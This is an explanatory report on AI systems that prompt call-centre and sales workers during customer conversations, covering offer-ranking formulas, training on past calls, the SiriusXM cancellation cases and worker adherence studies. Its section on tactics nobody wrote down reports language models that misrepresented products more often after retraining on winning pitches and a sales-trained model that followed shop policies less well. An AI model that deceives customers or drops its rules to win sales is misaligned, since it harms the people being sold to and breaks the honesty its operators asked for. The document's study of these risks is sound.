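# AI systems that steer human workers who then persuade customers

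## What does it mean for an AI to steer a worker who persuades someone else?

Software steers a worker when it influences what the worker says, offers or recommends to someone else. Many companies now use software that follows a worker's conversation with a customer and shows the worker, in real time, what to say or offer next. Call centres provide the best-documented examples. Other steering tools rank sales prospects so that a salesperson knows whom to ring, or show a doctor a message during a patient's visit. The customer hears a person, but part of the influence comes from a system that an employer, or sometimes in medicine an outside sponsor, has set up to raise a measured outcome such as sales or prescriptions.

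A customer calls a phone company to cancel a contract. The call is invented, but its steps follow Google Cloud's *AI coach*, a guide for companies that configure Google's live coaching tool. Software transcribes the call as it happens. Someone at the company has already written an instruction that pairs a condition (the customer wants to cancel) with an action for the worker to take. When the transcript meets the condition, the worker sees an on-screen prompt to ask why the customer wants to leave. The customer says the bill has gone up. The screen then shows a retention offer (a discount or extra for a customer who would otherwise leave) and a drafted sentence that begins by acknowledging the customer's frustration. The worker reads the sentence aloud more or less as written, and the customer stays.

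The suggestion on the screen is a live prompt. The worker's act of passing it on, word for word or adapted, is the relay.

### Who is in the chain

The employer has the worker use the system and chooses its objective, the measured outcome that the system should raise. The employer also decides which goals take priority when they conflict. Google Cloud's guide includes a sample ranking that puts security checks first, followed by customer retention, resolving the customer's issue, and selling extras. Under that ranking, a caller who reports a fault and threatens to leave would get the retention offer before the repair. An employer could just as easily reverse the ranking, and the customer couldn't tell which one was in use.

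The vendor builds the system and sells it on results. Pega's *Turn your contact center into a revenue center*, a sales page from an American software company, promises more accepted offers, fewer departing customers and smaller discounts. The software limits discounts by applying a personal budget to each customer. A caller who gets a little off the bill may credit a sympathetic worker for the amount, even though the budget had more influence on it.

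The worker hears the customer and sees the system's prompt. *Showing recommendations in Pega Next-Best-Action Advisor* describes the screen a worker uses with a customer whose contract is about to end. The worker selects "Negotiate Retention" and then sees what the customer pays now, what the recommended packages would cost, and a badge that marks the account's owner. The worker can also lift the cost limit and look at other recommendations, and so still has some choice. Workers also have their own motives, which may include earning a bonus for keeping customers and not wanting to badger people.

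The customer knows the least about how the offer was made. They know who they called and why, and they may have heard that the company records its calls, but nothing in the conversation shows them that software proposed the offer or why it did.

SiriusXM, the American satellite radio company, uses software from Pega to guide its call-centre workers. In an undated case study, *SiriusXM retains customers and expands relationships with Pega*, Pega reports that SiriusXM's offshore call centres receive more than 12 million calls a year. The software, now in 15 centres, selects offers by how likely the customer is to accept and by the average monthly revenue. It also adapts the script to the customer's listening habits, type of radio and subscription. Pega, which sells the software, reports that more customers stayed but gives no number.

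New York's Attorney General sued SiriusXM over its cancellation calls in December 2023, and the trial court's decision, *People v Sirius XM Radio Inc* (Supreme Court, New York County, 2024), describes how workers were trained. The company taught them to treat every "No" as a request for more information. They presented offers one at a time, usually four or five at most, though some callers heard seven. Part of the workers' incentives depended on how many subscribers they kept. SiriusXM replied that many people who call to cancel actually want a discount, and that its training also told workers to be quick with anyone who simply no longer wanted the service. The judge found the process frustrating but not deceptive, since customers knew from the start that they would have to talk to someone. However, the judge ruled that it broke a federal law that requires a "simple" way to stop recurring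 charges.

An appeal court upheld that decision in *Matter of People v Sirius XM Radio Inc* (2025). In April 2026 the trial court, in *People v Sirius XM Radio LLC* (2026), barred the company from combining multi-tiered scripts, multiple offers and pressure tactics when New Yorkers who subscribed online try to cancel. The judges dealt with scripts, offers and training but did not discuss Pega's software, so their rulings are good evidence of what such calls can be like but don't show what the software added.

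### Forms of steering

An AI can steer a worker in several ways, such as by prompting the worker to make a retention offer during a call. These ways differ in when the worker receives the guidance and how much of the wording the worker chooses.

- Live wording puts a sentence, or a template for one, on the screen. In one of Google Cloud's sample instructions, a customer's question about trading in a device triggers a prompt to recommend a protection plan and to add that it can bring better trade-in values later.
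- Behavioural cues concern manner: slow down, show empathy, stop interrupting. Cogito's *Real-Time Coaching and Guidance for Your Agents* advertises software that analyses more than 200 acoustic signals and produces its cues within a few hundred milliseconds.
- Recommended offers name a product or a discount and may leave the wording to the worker.
- Lead scoring ranks customers by predicted likelihood of buying, so that workers know whom to approach. Salesforce's *Get Started with Einstein Next Best Action* describes something close to it, a recommendation that a renewals worker send an offer to a customer who is likely to buy an add-on.
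- Clinical decision support alerts appear in a medical record system and prompt a clinician to consider an action, such as a test or a drug, for the patient at hand.
- Scoring after the call grades what the worker said. Tod Chisholm, a business-services executive, notes in *The Rise of AI as a Real-Time Coach* that software can review every call, where human reviewers could manage only a sample, and can check whether workers kept to the script. The score comes too late for that customer, but it gives the worker a reason to handle the next one differently.

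One product can combine most of these. NICE's *Real-Time Interaction Guidance*, a manual for administrators of a widely sold call-centre system, describes alerts triggered by phrases such as "cancel my account" and by things the worker has left out. Some of those omissions matter to the customer, so steering can prompt a disclosure as easily as a sales line. For example, one alert appears if the worker has not mentioned within 30 seconds that the company may record the call.

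The same system scores the worker's manner live, on whichever of two scales the employer chooses. One tracks customer satisfaction, and the other, labelled "Likelihood to Buy", tracks behaviours that help to close a sale. Both include empathy. The workers' version of the manual, NICE's *Real-Time Interaction Guidance in MAX*, describes an imaginary company that measures its sales team for one quarter on skills that include finding out what customers need. The next quarter it switches to "Presumptive Selling", "Overcome Objections" and "Demonstrate Empathy". A customer speaking to that team has no way to know that the worker's warmth is being measured as a sales skill, though the worker may well mean it.

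### Persuasion, manipulation and management

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of them from Google DeepMind, use "persuasion" to mean influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist. The term covers both rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

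On the cancellation call, a worker who tells the customer about a cheaper plan that fits their usage is using rational persuasion, while one who falsely says the offer will end when the customer hangs up is manipulating them. Many calls will contain both. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health evidence and shames the client's body in the same session.

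Their definitions don't quite fit a steered call. They cover AI outputs that reach "users" and change what those users believe or do, but when software steers a worker, the worker is the user and the customer is the person to be persuaded. El-Sayed and colleagues do include AI text that one person uses verbatim to persuade another, but they exclude general advice on how to be persuasive. Wording supplied to the worker during a call clearly counts. A cue to show empathy looks more like general advice, except that it arrives during a conversation and concerns one particular customer.

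A later paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), builds on this work and describes manipulation as *deliberately* subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy. When an employer, a vendor and a worker all contribute to one sentence spoken to a customer, it is unclear whose deliberation should count. Philosophers also dispute whether manipulation requires intention.

For the worker, the same software is a form of management. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines algorithmic management as the use of software to automate, fully or partly, tasks that human managers traditionally did. In its survey of employers, the OECD asked about tools that instruct, monitor and evaluate workers. NICE's system does all three on a single call. A supervisor can watch the live score, so a worker deciding whether to read out a prompt is also deciding how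 to look to the supervisor.

### Chatbots, and AI that workers choose for themselves

A company can let a chatbot talk to customers directly, or it can keep its workers and give them an AI assistant. Kenrick Cai (2025) of Reuters contrasts the two strategies in *Verizon says Google AI for customer service agents has led to sales jump*. Klarna, a Swedish payments group, chose to replace customer service staff with AI. Verizon, the American phone company, kept its 28,000-person service team and gave it an assistant built on Google's models. The assistant finds answers to customers' questions, which shortens calls and frees time for selling. Sales through the team rose by nearly 40% after the rollout began in July 2024, according to the head of Verizon's consumer business, who described the change as "reskilling in real time from customer care agents to selling agents". This is the company's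 own before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't separate the software's effect from the effect of telling service staff to sell.

A customer who talks to a chatbot can at least learn that it is a machine and discount what it tells them. If a customer on a steered call asks whether they are speaking to a person, the worker can truthfully say yes, and the customer still won't know that an AI is prompting the worker.

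Steering also differs from a worker's own use of AI. A salesperson who asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with a difficult client chooses the moment, the question and the tool, and can keep the answer private. With NICE's system, the employer chooses the behaviours and the trigger phrases. Workers cannot interact with the guidance panel, except that those on one version of the software can collapse it, and the monitoring continues even then. The boundary is sometimes unclear, because an assistant like Verizon's also answers questions that the worker needs answered anyway. A case counts as steering if someone other than the worker set the objective and decided when the software should intervene.

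### From printed scripts to software

Employers told workers what to say to customers long before AI systems did. A printed script let a company fix the wording of thousands of calls, but the script could not change in response to what a customer said, and managers who sampled a few recordings had only a rough idea of which workers were following it.

Whisper coaching solved the first of these problems on a small scale. A supervisor listens in on a live call and gives advice that only the worker can hear. Vonage, a business-telephone vendor, openly acknowledges on its page *Whisper Coaching* that such conversations "may not be as one-on-one as the customers think". It considers this harmless, since good advice helps the caller too. But it complains that a supervisor can attend to only so many calls and may be listening to the wrong one.

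Early coaching software analysed mostly tone of voice. *Emotional Intelligence*, a short article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Cogito's program prompted workers who were talking too fast to slow down, finish the thought and ask an open question. At least three dozen American call centres had bought the program when the article appeared. Newer tools also analyse the words of the conversation and draft the worker's reply. Such software can guide every call, as a printed script can, and also respond somewhat as a supervisor would. Vonage still wants managers involved, both to catch errors and to keep the suggestions in line with "the business's objectives".

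### What the human in the middle might change

One can reasonably argue that the worker makes AI persuasion safer. A worker can notice that a caller is confused or short of money and not make the offer. Workers have consciences, and a customer can complain about them by name. SiriusXM's experience gives this argument some support. Its training left the number of offers partly to the worker's judgement, and Pega reports that workers were circumventing some of the company's retention strategies before the new software arrived. Pega mentions this as a fault to fix, alongside workers' struggles with the old system, so mercy towards callers is only one possible explanation. Still, if workers often hold back offers to protect callers, they keep the worst prompts from reaching customers.

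The rival hypothesis is that the worker amplifies the AI's influence. Customers may believe a friendly human voice where they would discount a machine, and they can't guard against software they don't know is there. Blame is also harder to assign when the worker read what was on the screen, the employer followed the vendor's template, and the vendor left the settings to the employer. Physical distance can make this harder still. In the SiriusXM appeal, the Appellate Division refused to let the Attorney General recover for customers outside New York because they had spoken to representatives in the Philippines, even though the company had developed the scheme in New York. That ruling concerned geography, not AI, but a claim can fail at more points when there are more steps between the AI and the customer.

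A worker could both weaken and strengthen the AI's persuasion on the same call. For example, the worker might leave out a false claim about a deadline but, by sounding decent and unhurried, make an overpriced plan easier to accept. Much of the AI's effect on the customer therefore depends on adherence, the share of live prompts or script lines that a worker follows, and on which ones the worker leaves out.

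## How does the software decide what the worker should say?

The software has only a few seconds to produce a live prompt before the conversation moves on. It turns speech into text, identifies what the customer is asking or objecting to, finds or drafts a reply, and selects a suggestion to show the worker. Much of the result depends on the objective the employer chose beforehand and the past conversations the vendor chose to train the software on.

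### From speech to a suggestion

*Enterprise Sales Copilot* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration system, built at Salesforce's research arm, for people who sell insurance by phone. A speech-to-text service transcribes the call as it happens. The program sends the last 60 seconds of the transcript to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and instructs it to look for questions about insurance products. If the model finds one, it returns the question, a category such as pricing or claims, and a confidence score.

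Next, the program searches a list of frequently asked questions by keyword, and the language model also writes a query for the product database. The model then turns the results into an answer of two to four sentences. The salesperson sees a card with the question, the answer, its source and the confidence score.

On 20 test questions, the stages from detecting a question to finishing the answer took 2.8 seconds on average. Salespeople who searched the same database by hand took about 40 seconds. The system detected all 20 questions, but every test item was a product question, so the test couldn't reveal false alarms. Qiu and colleagues also didn't report how many of the answers were correct, which matters because a salesperson has little time to check an answer mid-conversation.

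Commercial coaching tools also look for intentions, objections and moods. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) illustrates how developers can frame intent detection as a multiple-choice question. The model receives what the customer just said and a list of 4 to 21 options, including "no intent", and picks the best match. Someone has to write that list, and if the customer's real need isn't on it, the model picks the nearest option or "no intent". *Redefining CX with Agentic AI* (Agrawal, De Maria and colleagues, 2025) describes Minerva CQ, a product for voice calls that combines intent detection with sentiment detection and a customer profile that it updates during the call.

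When the software detects an objection, it can apply a rule that somebody wrote in advance. *Convo real-time sales assistant* (Foroudian, 2026) describes a product whose users write their own "when-then" cues. In one example, when the customer questions the price, the seller asks what price they expected. The question sounds like curiosity but also gives the seller a figure to work from.

Most of these systems show their output only to the worker. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Quiq launches Voice Assist for live customer calls* that Quiq's Voice Assist can also send the customer order details or a gift voucher while the worker is still talking. Some of the software's influence can therefore reach the customer without going through the worker.

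### What an administrator can configure

An employer's administrator decides much of what appears on the screen by filling in a form. Google Cloud's *Create and configure an AI coach generator* gives "upsell-pixel-watch", after Google's smartwatch, as a sample name for a set of instructions. The administrator writes the conditions and actions and chooses when the model should evaluate the conversation, for example after each customer message. The administrator can then type both sides of an imaginary conversation into a simulator to see which prompts appear.

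Administrators can leave the wording to the model or control it with a template. One of Google Cloud's templates reads "Since we've been talking about ..., I'd like to recommend ... because ...". The employer supplies a shortlist of products and can add pairings, such as humidifiers for people who ask about air conditioners. The model picks a product from the shortlist and writes the reason, which may be a good one but is written to support something the employer already wanted to sell.

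The same form can protect customers. Google Cloud's sample glossary defines a "vulnerable customer" as someone who is in financial hardship, has a physical disability or chronic health condition, or is facing abuse or otherwise unsafe. The software can also advise a worker not to attempt a sale. An employer could combine the two by writing an instruction that stops sales prompts once a caller mentions debt, but the definition has no effect on those prompts until someone writes that instruction.

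Administrators also choose which behaviours are scored. The lists of behaviours behind NICE's satisfaction and sales scores only partly overlap. "Set Expectations", which includes telling customers what will happen next, appears only on the satisfaction list. The sales list includes "Ask for the Sale", which means ending the conversation by encouraging a transaction. A salesperson who carefully explains what happens when a free trial ends may therefore get no credit for it in the live score.

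### Ranking the offers

When several offers suit the same caller, the software needs a way to choose between them. Google's sample configuration uses a fixed order of priorities. Other systems calculate a score. ServiceNow's *Configure the arbitration parameters in Recommended Actions* (2024) describes a formula whose values an administrator can change, though the company advises keeping the defaults in most cases.

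Pega's *Action arbitration*, a training page that uses an imaginary bank, sets out the calculation in full. Rules first remove offers that the customer can't have or shouldn't get. For example, the bank doesn't offer a 30-year mortgage to someone with large debts. The software then scores each remaining offer:

priority = P × C × V × L

P is propensity, the predicted probability that the customer will respond well, for instance by accepting. C is a weight for context, which favours a retention offer when a customer calls to close an account. V is the offer's financial value to the business. L is a lever that managers can adjust by hand, for example when the mortgage department wants more sales. Pega's *Prioritizing actions based on customer relevance and business priority* (2022) describes an older version in which administrators can switch off each factor.

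The formula accounts for the customer's interests only indirectly. People tend to accept offers that suit them, which raises P, and the suitability rules remove some bad matches. Pega illustrates V with a customer who is eligible for both a 15-year and a 25-year mortgage. The software ranks the 25-year mortgage higher because it is more profitable for the bank, though some customers would also prefer it for the lower monthly payments.

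The same arithmetic can rank customers instead of offers, which is how lead scoring can decide whom an insurance agent rings first.

### Why the objective matters more than the wording

In an invented example, a phone company's software can prompt a worker to make a caller one of two offers. C and L are the same for both, so the choice depends only on the chance of a sale and the margin.

| | Offer A | Offer B |
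|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sale | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Margin on each sale | £40 | £90 |
| Expected margin per caller | £12.00 | £18.00 |
| Buyers who later cancel | 5% | 40% |
| Expected margin after cancellations | £11.40 | £10.80 |

Over 1,000 callers, offer B would bring 200 sales and 80 cancellations, while offer A would bring 300 sales and 15 cancellations. If the objective is the margin on sales, the worker sees a prompt for B. If each cancellation loses the company its margin and the objective counts that loss, the worker sees a prompt for A for the same caller and offers.

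Counting cancellations protects customers less than it seems to. B falls behind A only when more than about 37% of its buyers cancel, so the software would still prompt B if a third of them did. The counting period matters too. If the company counts only the first month, and half of the cancellations for each offer come later, B scores £14.40 against £11.70 for A and returns to the top. The company could also raise B's score by making it harder to cancel, which would leave unhappy buyers worse off.

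Some customers are harmed but never cancel. A customer who pays for B for two years and barely uses it counts as a success under either objective, as does one who regrets the purchase but dreads another phone call. To detect this harm, the employer would have to measure something other than cancellations, such as whether customers use what they bought.

Making the prompt for B warmer, shorter or more polite wouldn't fix this, because the worker would still be offering B. *Action Directed GPT-2*, by Cresta, an American vendor of coaching software, describes an early system that separates the choice of action from the wording. It suggests a reply to suit the next best action, such as "Ask for a sale".

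The objective can also shape the wording. Suppose a franker description of B cut the chance of selling it from 0.20 to 0.12. B's expected margin would fall to £10.80, and under the first objective the software would switch to A. If the software could choose between the two descriptions of B, it would choose the less frank one because it sells more. A company that wants honest prompts therefore has to reward honesty in the objective or impose it as a rule.

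### How past conversations become training data

Administrators write some prompts, but a model can also learn what to suggest from the conversations of a company's staff. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a chat assistant at a large American firm that sells business software. The firm's support workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small-business owners. With the assistant, they resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average.

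The assistant's vendor started with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on the firm's past chats. Each chat had labels for its outcome, such as whether the worker had resolved the problem and how long it took. The vendor gave extra weight to chats by top performers, which helped the model learn skills that are hard to write down as rules, such as judging when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer. The vendor then trained the model again to favour replies that expressed empathy or offered suitable technical documents, and to avoid unprofessional language.

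The model learned that phrases like "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" were associated with good outcomes. When it had too little training data on a topic, it made no suggestion and the worker replied alone. The labels were based on solving problems quickly, so the model learned to sound like workers who do that. If a vendor had labelled the same kind of chats by sales, the model would have learned to imitate people who sell.

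The software next records what the worker did with each suggestion. This is fairly easy in a text chat. The vendor in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study counted a worker as having followed a suggestion if they copied it or typed something very similar. On a phone call, a second model can use the transcript to label actions yes or no, such as whether the worker verified the caller's identity. The software can also score the worker's manner. NICE's *Agent Behavior Insights Report* shows supervisors a score for each worker on each behaviour, from 0 (strongly negative) to 10 (strongly positive).

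A record of whether a worker followed a prompt doesn't explain why. If a worker ignores a prompt because the caller sounds confused, the log may look the same as if the worker had missed it. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Airbnb, the home-rental company, asked support workers for their reasons. Forty workers compared two suggested replies to a customer's message and recorded which was better, whether they used it and why. They also marked which retrieved documents were relevant and what information was missing.

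Airbnb then used the answers to retrain the models that find documents, rank them and write replies. When Airbnb had collected such feedback separately, after the event, an update took three months. The new method cut this to weeks, and workers adopted 4.5% more of the suggestions than before.

The choice of training label affected the results in the Airbnb study. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the replies that workers clearly preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citations matched human-chosen documents less closely than before. When they kept only preferred replies that workers had also used, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but the citations improved. Workers seem to have preferred some replies that they wouldn't have sent.

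Customers also supply training data. When a company sends customers a new offer, the software first tries it on 2% of them and widens the group as responses come in, according to Pega's *Understanding Next-Best-Action Designer arbitration*. Pega treats the model as mature after 200 positive responses. If a positive response means accepting the offer, customers who accept it and later regret it still help spread it to others.

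The best workers contribute the most to this process, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that these workers' value to the firm now includes the data they produce. The researchers suggest that firms may need to pay workers for that contribution. They also warn that, in the longer term, top workers who come to rely on the suggestions may invent fewer new solutions for later models to learn from.

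### Tactics that nobody wrote down

Vendors of sales tools advertise the same method with sales as the outcome. Cresta's *Accelerate revenue growth across every conversation* promises to find "seller behaviors that correlate with conversion and upsell" and to reinforce the closing techniques of top performers. Some of those behaviours will be good salesmanship, such as asking what the customer needs, but a correlation with sales can't distinguish them from pressure.

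In another invented example, a company has recordings of 1,000 sales calls. In 200 of them, the seller said "I can only hold this price while you're on the line", and 60 of those customers (30%) bought. In the other 800 calls, 160 customers (20%) bought. The company trains a model on transcripts of the 220 calls that ended in a sale. The sentence appears in 20% of all the calls but in 27% of the successful ones, so the model learns to suggest it more often than sellers used to say it. Nobody wrote an instruction to invent a deadline, and the transcripts don't record whether the deadline was real.

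Retraining can make the sentence more common. If workers say it as often as the model suggests it, and the two success rates stay the same, it will appear in 27% of the next batch of calls, then 36%, then 46%. But the success rates might change. Workers may have used the sentence only with customers who had nearly decided to buy, in which case it wasn't raising sales. Its apparent advantage would then shrink as the software spread it to other customers, and its use would stop growing, but many customers would have heard about a false deadline by then.

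In an experiment that comes close to this, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) had two small language models write competing sales pitches for real electronics products, and 20 simulated customers chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then retrained the models on the winning pitches. Although they had instructed the models to stay truthful, both misrepresented products more often after training. The rate rose from 0.91% of pitches to 1.43% in one model and from 2.28% to 2.41% in the other. A second training method, which also used the simulated customers' reasons, raised the rates from the same starting points to 1.27% and 2.60%.

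These rates are low, and the simulated customers read pitches instead of talking to a salesperson. The first model gained almost nothing in sales, so its extra misrepresentation can't simply have been a side effect of selling more. The second model did become more persuasive, including to real people, who chose its post-retraining pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

A developer can train against such tactics. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested Javo, a chatbot that sells to website visitors without a human worker in between. Tannenbaum founded and runs the company behind it. Part of Javo's training used pairs of seller messages from similar points in past conversations. It rewarded the message that came before a sign of progress, such as a stated wish to buy, over the one that came before the customer stalled or left. Software can learn unwritten tactics directly from this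 kind of training, whether they are good or bad. Javo also trained on 34,000 examples of restraint, such as not offering discounts that the shop's policy doesn't allow.

Tannenbaum also tested a version of Javo without those examples. It scored 7.13 out of 10 on a simulated sales test, compared with 7.01 for the full version, a difference that could be chance. On a test that required following a shop's policies, it succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 73% for the full version. The underlying model scored 65% on that test before any sales training, so learning to sell seems to have made it worse at following the rules, and the examples of restraint seem to have corrected this.

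In a live trial on 100 websites, the full version also had instructions and filters against pressure tactics. Auditors found false scarcity, false urgency or invented social proof in 0.01% of the messages they checked. So learning from sales need not lead to pressure, at least when someone has listed the tactics to avoid and checks for them. A tactic missing from the list could still get through.

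### Advice for the buyer or for the seller

A general-purpose assistant that a shopper consults has a different objective from software that prompts a salesperson. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, November 2026) describes the assistant as aligned with the buyer, meaning it should help people compare options and leave them free to buy nothing. A sales representative also has to move a suitable buyer towards a purchase. The paper argues that an assistant's apparent reluctance to sell can be good for its users, and that merchants should use a separate sales agent with safeguards. Tannenbaum has a commercial interest in this recommendation because the company behind Javo sells such an agent.

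The paper's first evidence comes from 279 replies that OpenAI's models gave between 2023 and 2025 to people who seemed to be asking what to buy. About 23% contained a phrase that recommended something, and 39% contained a qualification such as "it depends". None contained any of the listed phrases for a next step, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". In newer answers from GPT-5.4, these next-step phrases never appeared when the question asked for a recommendation, but appeared about 10% of the time when the question mentioned buying or booking. These counts rely on lists of phrases, so they measure the assistants' wording, not the quality of their advice.

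An experiment in the same paper bears more directly on steering. Tannenbaum gave a small OpenAI model five invented shopping problems twice, with the same product facts each time. The model was told to act as a truthful general assistant in one run and as a responsible sales representative in the other. It proposed a concrete next step in all five cases as a sales representative, but in only two as an assistant. In each role, it clearly picked the right product in three of the five cases. It also offered to do things it could not do, such as ship a cable, in four cases as a sales representative and two as an assistant.

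In one case, a customer needed an office but might outgrow it after six months. One option had a six-month term, and the other cost less per month but lasted 24 months. The model made no clear choice as a general assistant, but as a sales representative it recommended the 24-month contract and offered to lock it in. Five cases are far too few to show how often this happens, and no human seller took part. But if that reply had appeared on a salesperson's screen, the salesperson would have had to remember the remark about six months to protect the customer.

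## How free is the worker to ignore the software?

A worker who notices that a live prompt is wrong for the customer still has to be able to leave it out. Most of the tools described so far have interfaces that allow this. The support workers in *Generative AI at Work* could ignore or edit every suggestion, and they ignored most of them. But refusing a prompt can still count against the worker when a supervisor reviews scores or the company calculates bonuses. Sociologists studied the same problem in service jobs long before AI generated the prompts.

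### Scripts before AI

Robin Leidner, an American sociologist, compared two scripted jobs in *Fast Food, Fast Talk* (1993). Leidner worked behind the counter at a McDonald's, and also trained with Combined Insurance's door-to-door life insurance sellers and followed them on their rounds. McDonald's gave its counter workers a fixed series of steps from the greeting to the thank-you, including suggesting an extra item. Combined's sellers memorised a whole pitch, including the jokes and gestures, and set replies to common objections. The company also trained them in positive thinking, so that they would believe in what they were doing.

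Many of the insurance sellers valued their script, even though it was tighter than the counter workers'. They earned commission, and the script gave them some control over householders who hadn't asked them to call. The counter workers had less to gain from their script, and they didn't always make the required suggestion. It still gave them some protection, because they could treat a customer's rudeness as a reaction to the routine and take it less personally.

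Leidner's comparison suggests that a worker's discretion helps the customer only when the worker has some reason to use it that way. The door-to-door sellers followed the script partly because it served their own interests, and more freedom to depart from it wouldn't have made them gentler with a reluctant householder.

Arlie Hochschild's *The Managed Heart* (1983) studies jobs in which the employer wants particular feelings from workers as well as particular words. Its main case is the flight attendants of Delta Air Lines. Hochschild calls their effort "emotional labor", which means managing one's own feelings, for a wage, to produce the right state of mind in someone else. A worker can put on an expression (surface acting) or try to feel what the job requires (deep acting). Delta's trainers taught deep acting by asking attendants to think of the cabin as their own living room and to imagine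 a private trouble that would excuse a passenger's bad behaviour.

When the airlines gave flight attendants more passengers and less time, some held back by smiling less broadly and less warmly. A supervisor would have had trouble proving that they were holding back, since they were still smiling.

Both kinds of slack depended on the employer being unable to watch every counter worker or measure every smile. Software now lets employers observe more of this, even in fast food. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) describes an AI assistant called Patty, which Burger King has been piloting through workers' headsets in 500 American restaurants. Patty can detect whether workers say "please", "thank you" and "welcome". Burger King says it helps managers understand service patterns and coach their teams, and denies that it scores individuals for using particular phrases.

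### How software manages

Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin reviewed research on workplace algorithms in *Algorithms at Work* (2020). They started from an older account, which held that to control work, any employer must direct it, evaluate it and discipline the people who do it. They argued that algorithms can do each of these in two ways.

- To direct work, software restricts what workers can see or do, or recommends a course of action.
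- To evaluate it, software records what workers do, and it rates them, often by combining several measures.
- To discipline workers, software helps the employer to replace people who perform poorly, or rewards those who perform well.

A live prompt by itself is only a recommendation, and a worker who thinks it is a poor one loses nothing by ignoring it. If the system also records whether the worker said the line, and those records count toward a rating that affects the worker's bonus, all three kinds of control apply to that line, even if the screen still words it as a polite suggestion.

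Kellogg, Valentine and Christin described how workers resist, for instance by ignoring an algorithm's advice, feeding it misleading data or discussing with colleagues how it works. Resisting is harder when workers don't know what the software measures.

*AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025) cites the OECD's survey of managers, in which over 70% reported that their firms used at least one automated tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. That category is broad and could include firms that don't score conversations.

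*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 British call-centre workers. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% were under constant voice recording, which typically included software that rates the emotional tone of a conversation (sentiment analysis). Rating every call instead of a sample should give a fairer average if the software rates the calls correctly.

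### What 5,172 support workers did with the suggestions

*Generative AI at Work* provides the best evidence on how workers treat live suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had records of 3 million text chats by 5,172 support workers, 1,636 of whom received the AI assistant during the study. The firm introduced it mainly in autumn 2020 and the following winter. Colleagues on the same team got the assistant at different times because the budget was limited and only two people ran the training sessions.

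Because the rollout was staggered, the researchers could compare how workers' results changed after they got the assistant with the change over the same months among workers who didn't yet have it. They also allowed for workers improving with experience. The table gives their main estimates.

| Measure | Average before the assistant | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
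| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 percentage points, which could be chance |
| Customer satisfaction (net promoter score) | 80 | Almost none |

Nearly all of the gain came from workers finishing chats sooner and handling more of them at once. Customers were about as satisfied as before.

Managers had decided who got the assistant first, and they might have favoured their strongest people. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a second analysis based on when the assistant first reached each worker's team. The estimated gain was larger, at 0.55 issues an hour. An earlier pilot, which randomly gave the assistant to about half of some 50 workers, also suggested a gain. However, the researchers had no data on the pilot's control group, so they had to compare the workers who got the assistant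 with everyone else.

The gains varied widely between workers. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant gain. New workers improved fastest. After two months with the assistant, they did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Among the most skilled workers, the share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly.

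#### Adherence

Workers followed 38% of the suggestions on average. Half of the monthly averages for individual workers fell between 23% and 50%. The spread was similar within teams and offices, so differences in how strict managers were don't seem to explain it. Some refusals were surely sensible, because the suggestions could be wrong or irrelevant. The assistant also ran on GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models, and workers may well accept more suggestions from a system that makes fewer mistakes.

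Workers who followed the suggestions more closely tended to improve more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided workers into fifths by how closely they followed the suggestions in the first month. Productivity rose by about 10% in the lowest fifth and by close to 25% in the highest. Part of that gap may reflect differences between workers who choose to follow suggestions and those who don't, or the suggestions may have suited some workers' chats better than others.

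Workers also followed more of the suggestions over time. The most reluctant third at first followed fewer than 20% of them, but that rate rose by more than half within five months. Workers with over a year in the job started lower than newcomers (30% compared with 37%) but caught up over the same period.

Adherence may have risen simply because workers learned that the suggestions were useful, but this explanation fits the most skilled workers less well. Their adherence rose as fast as everyone else's, although they gained little speed and the quality of their chats slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some of them relied on the assistant too much, since accepting an adequate reply takes less effort than writing a good one. If so, workers can lose the habit of rejecting suggestions without anyone ordering them to comply.

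Pay may also have influenced whether workers followed the suggestions. The firm didn't require them to, but it paid bonuses for targets such as chats per hour or the share of issues resolved. Managers estimated that these bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical worker's take-home pay. Workers could stop to write a better answer than the one on the screen, but that took time they could have spent on the next chat.

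The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems, where chats became 14% shorter, compared with about 10% for the most common ones. This is probably because workers already knew how to handle common problems, such as resetting a password. The assistant therefore helped most where workers had less experience to check its suggestions against.

#### What workers kept when the software failed

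The assistant occasionally broke down, which let the researchers see how workers performed without it. Workers who had used it for only a month were hardly faster during a breakdown than before they first got it. After three months, they were faster even without its suggestions. This improvement appeared among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimates are rough.

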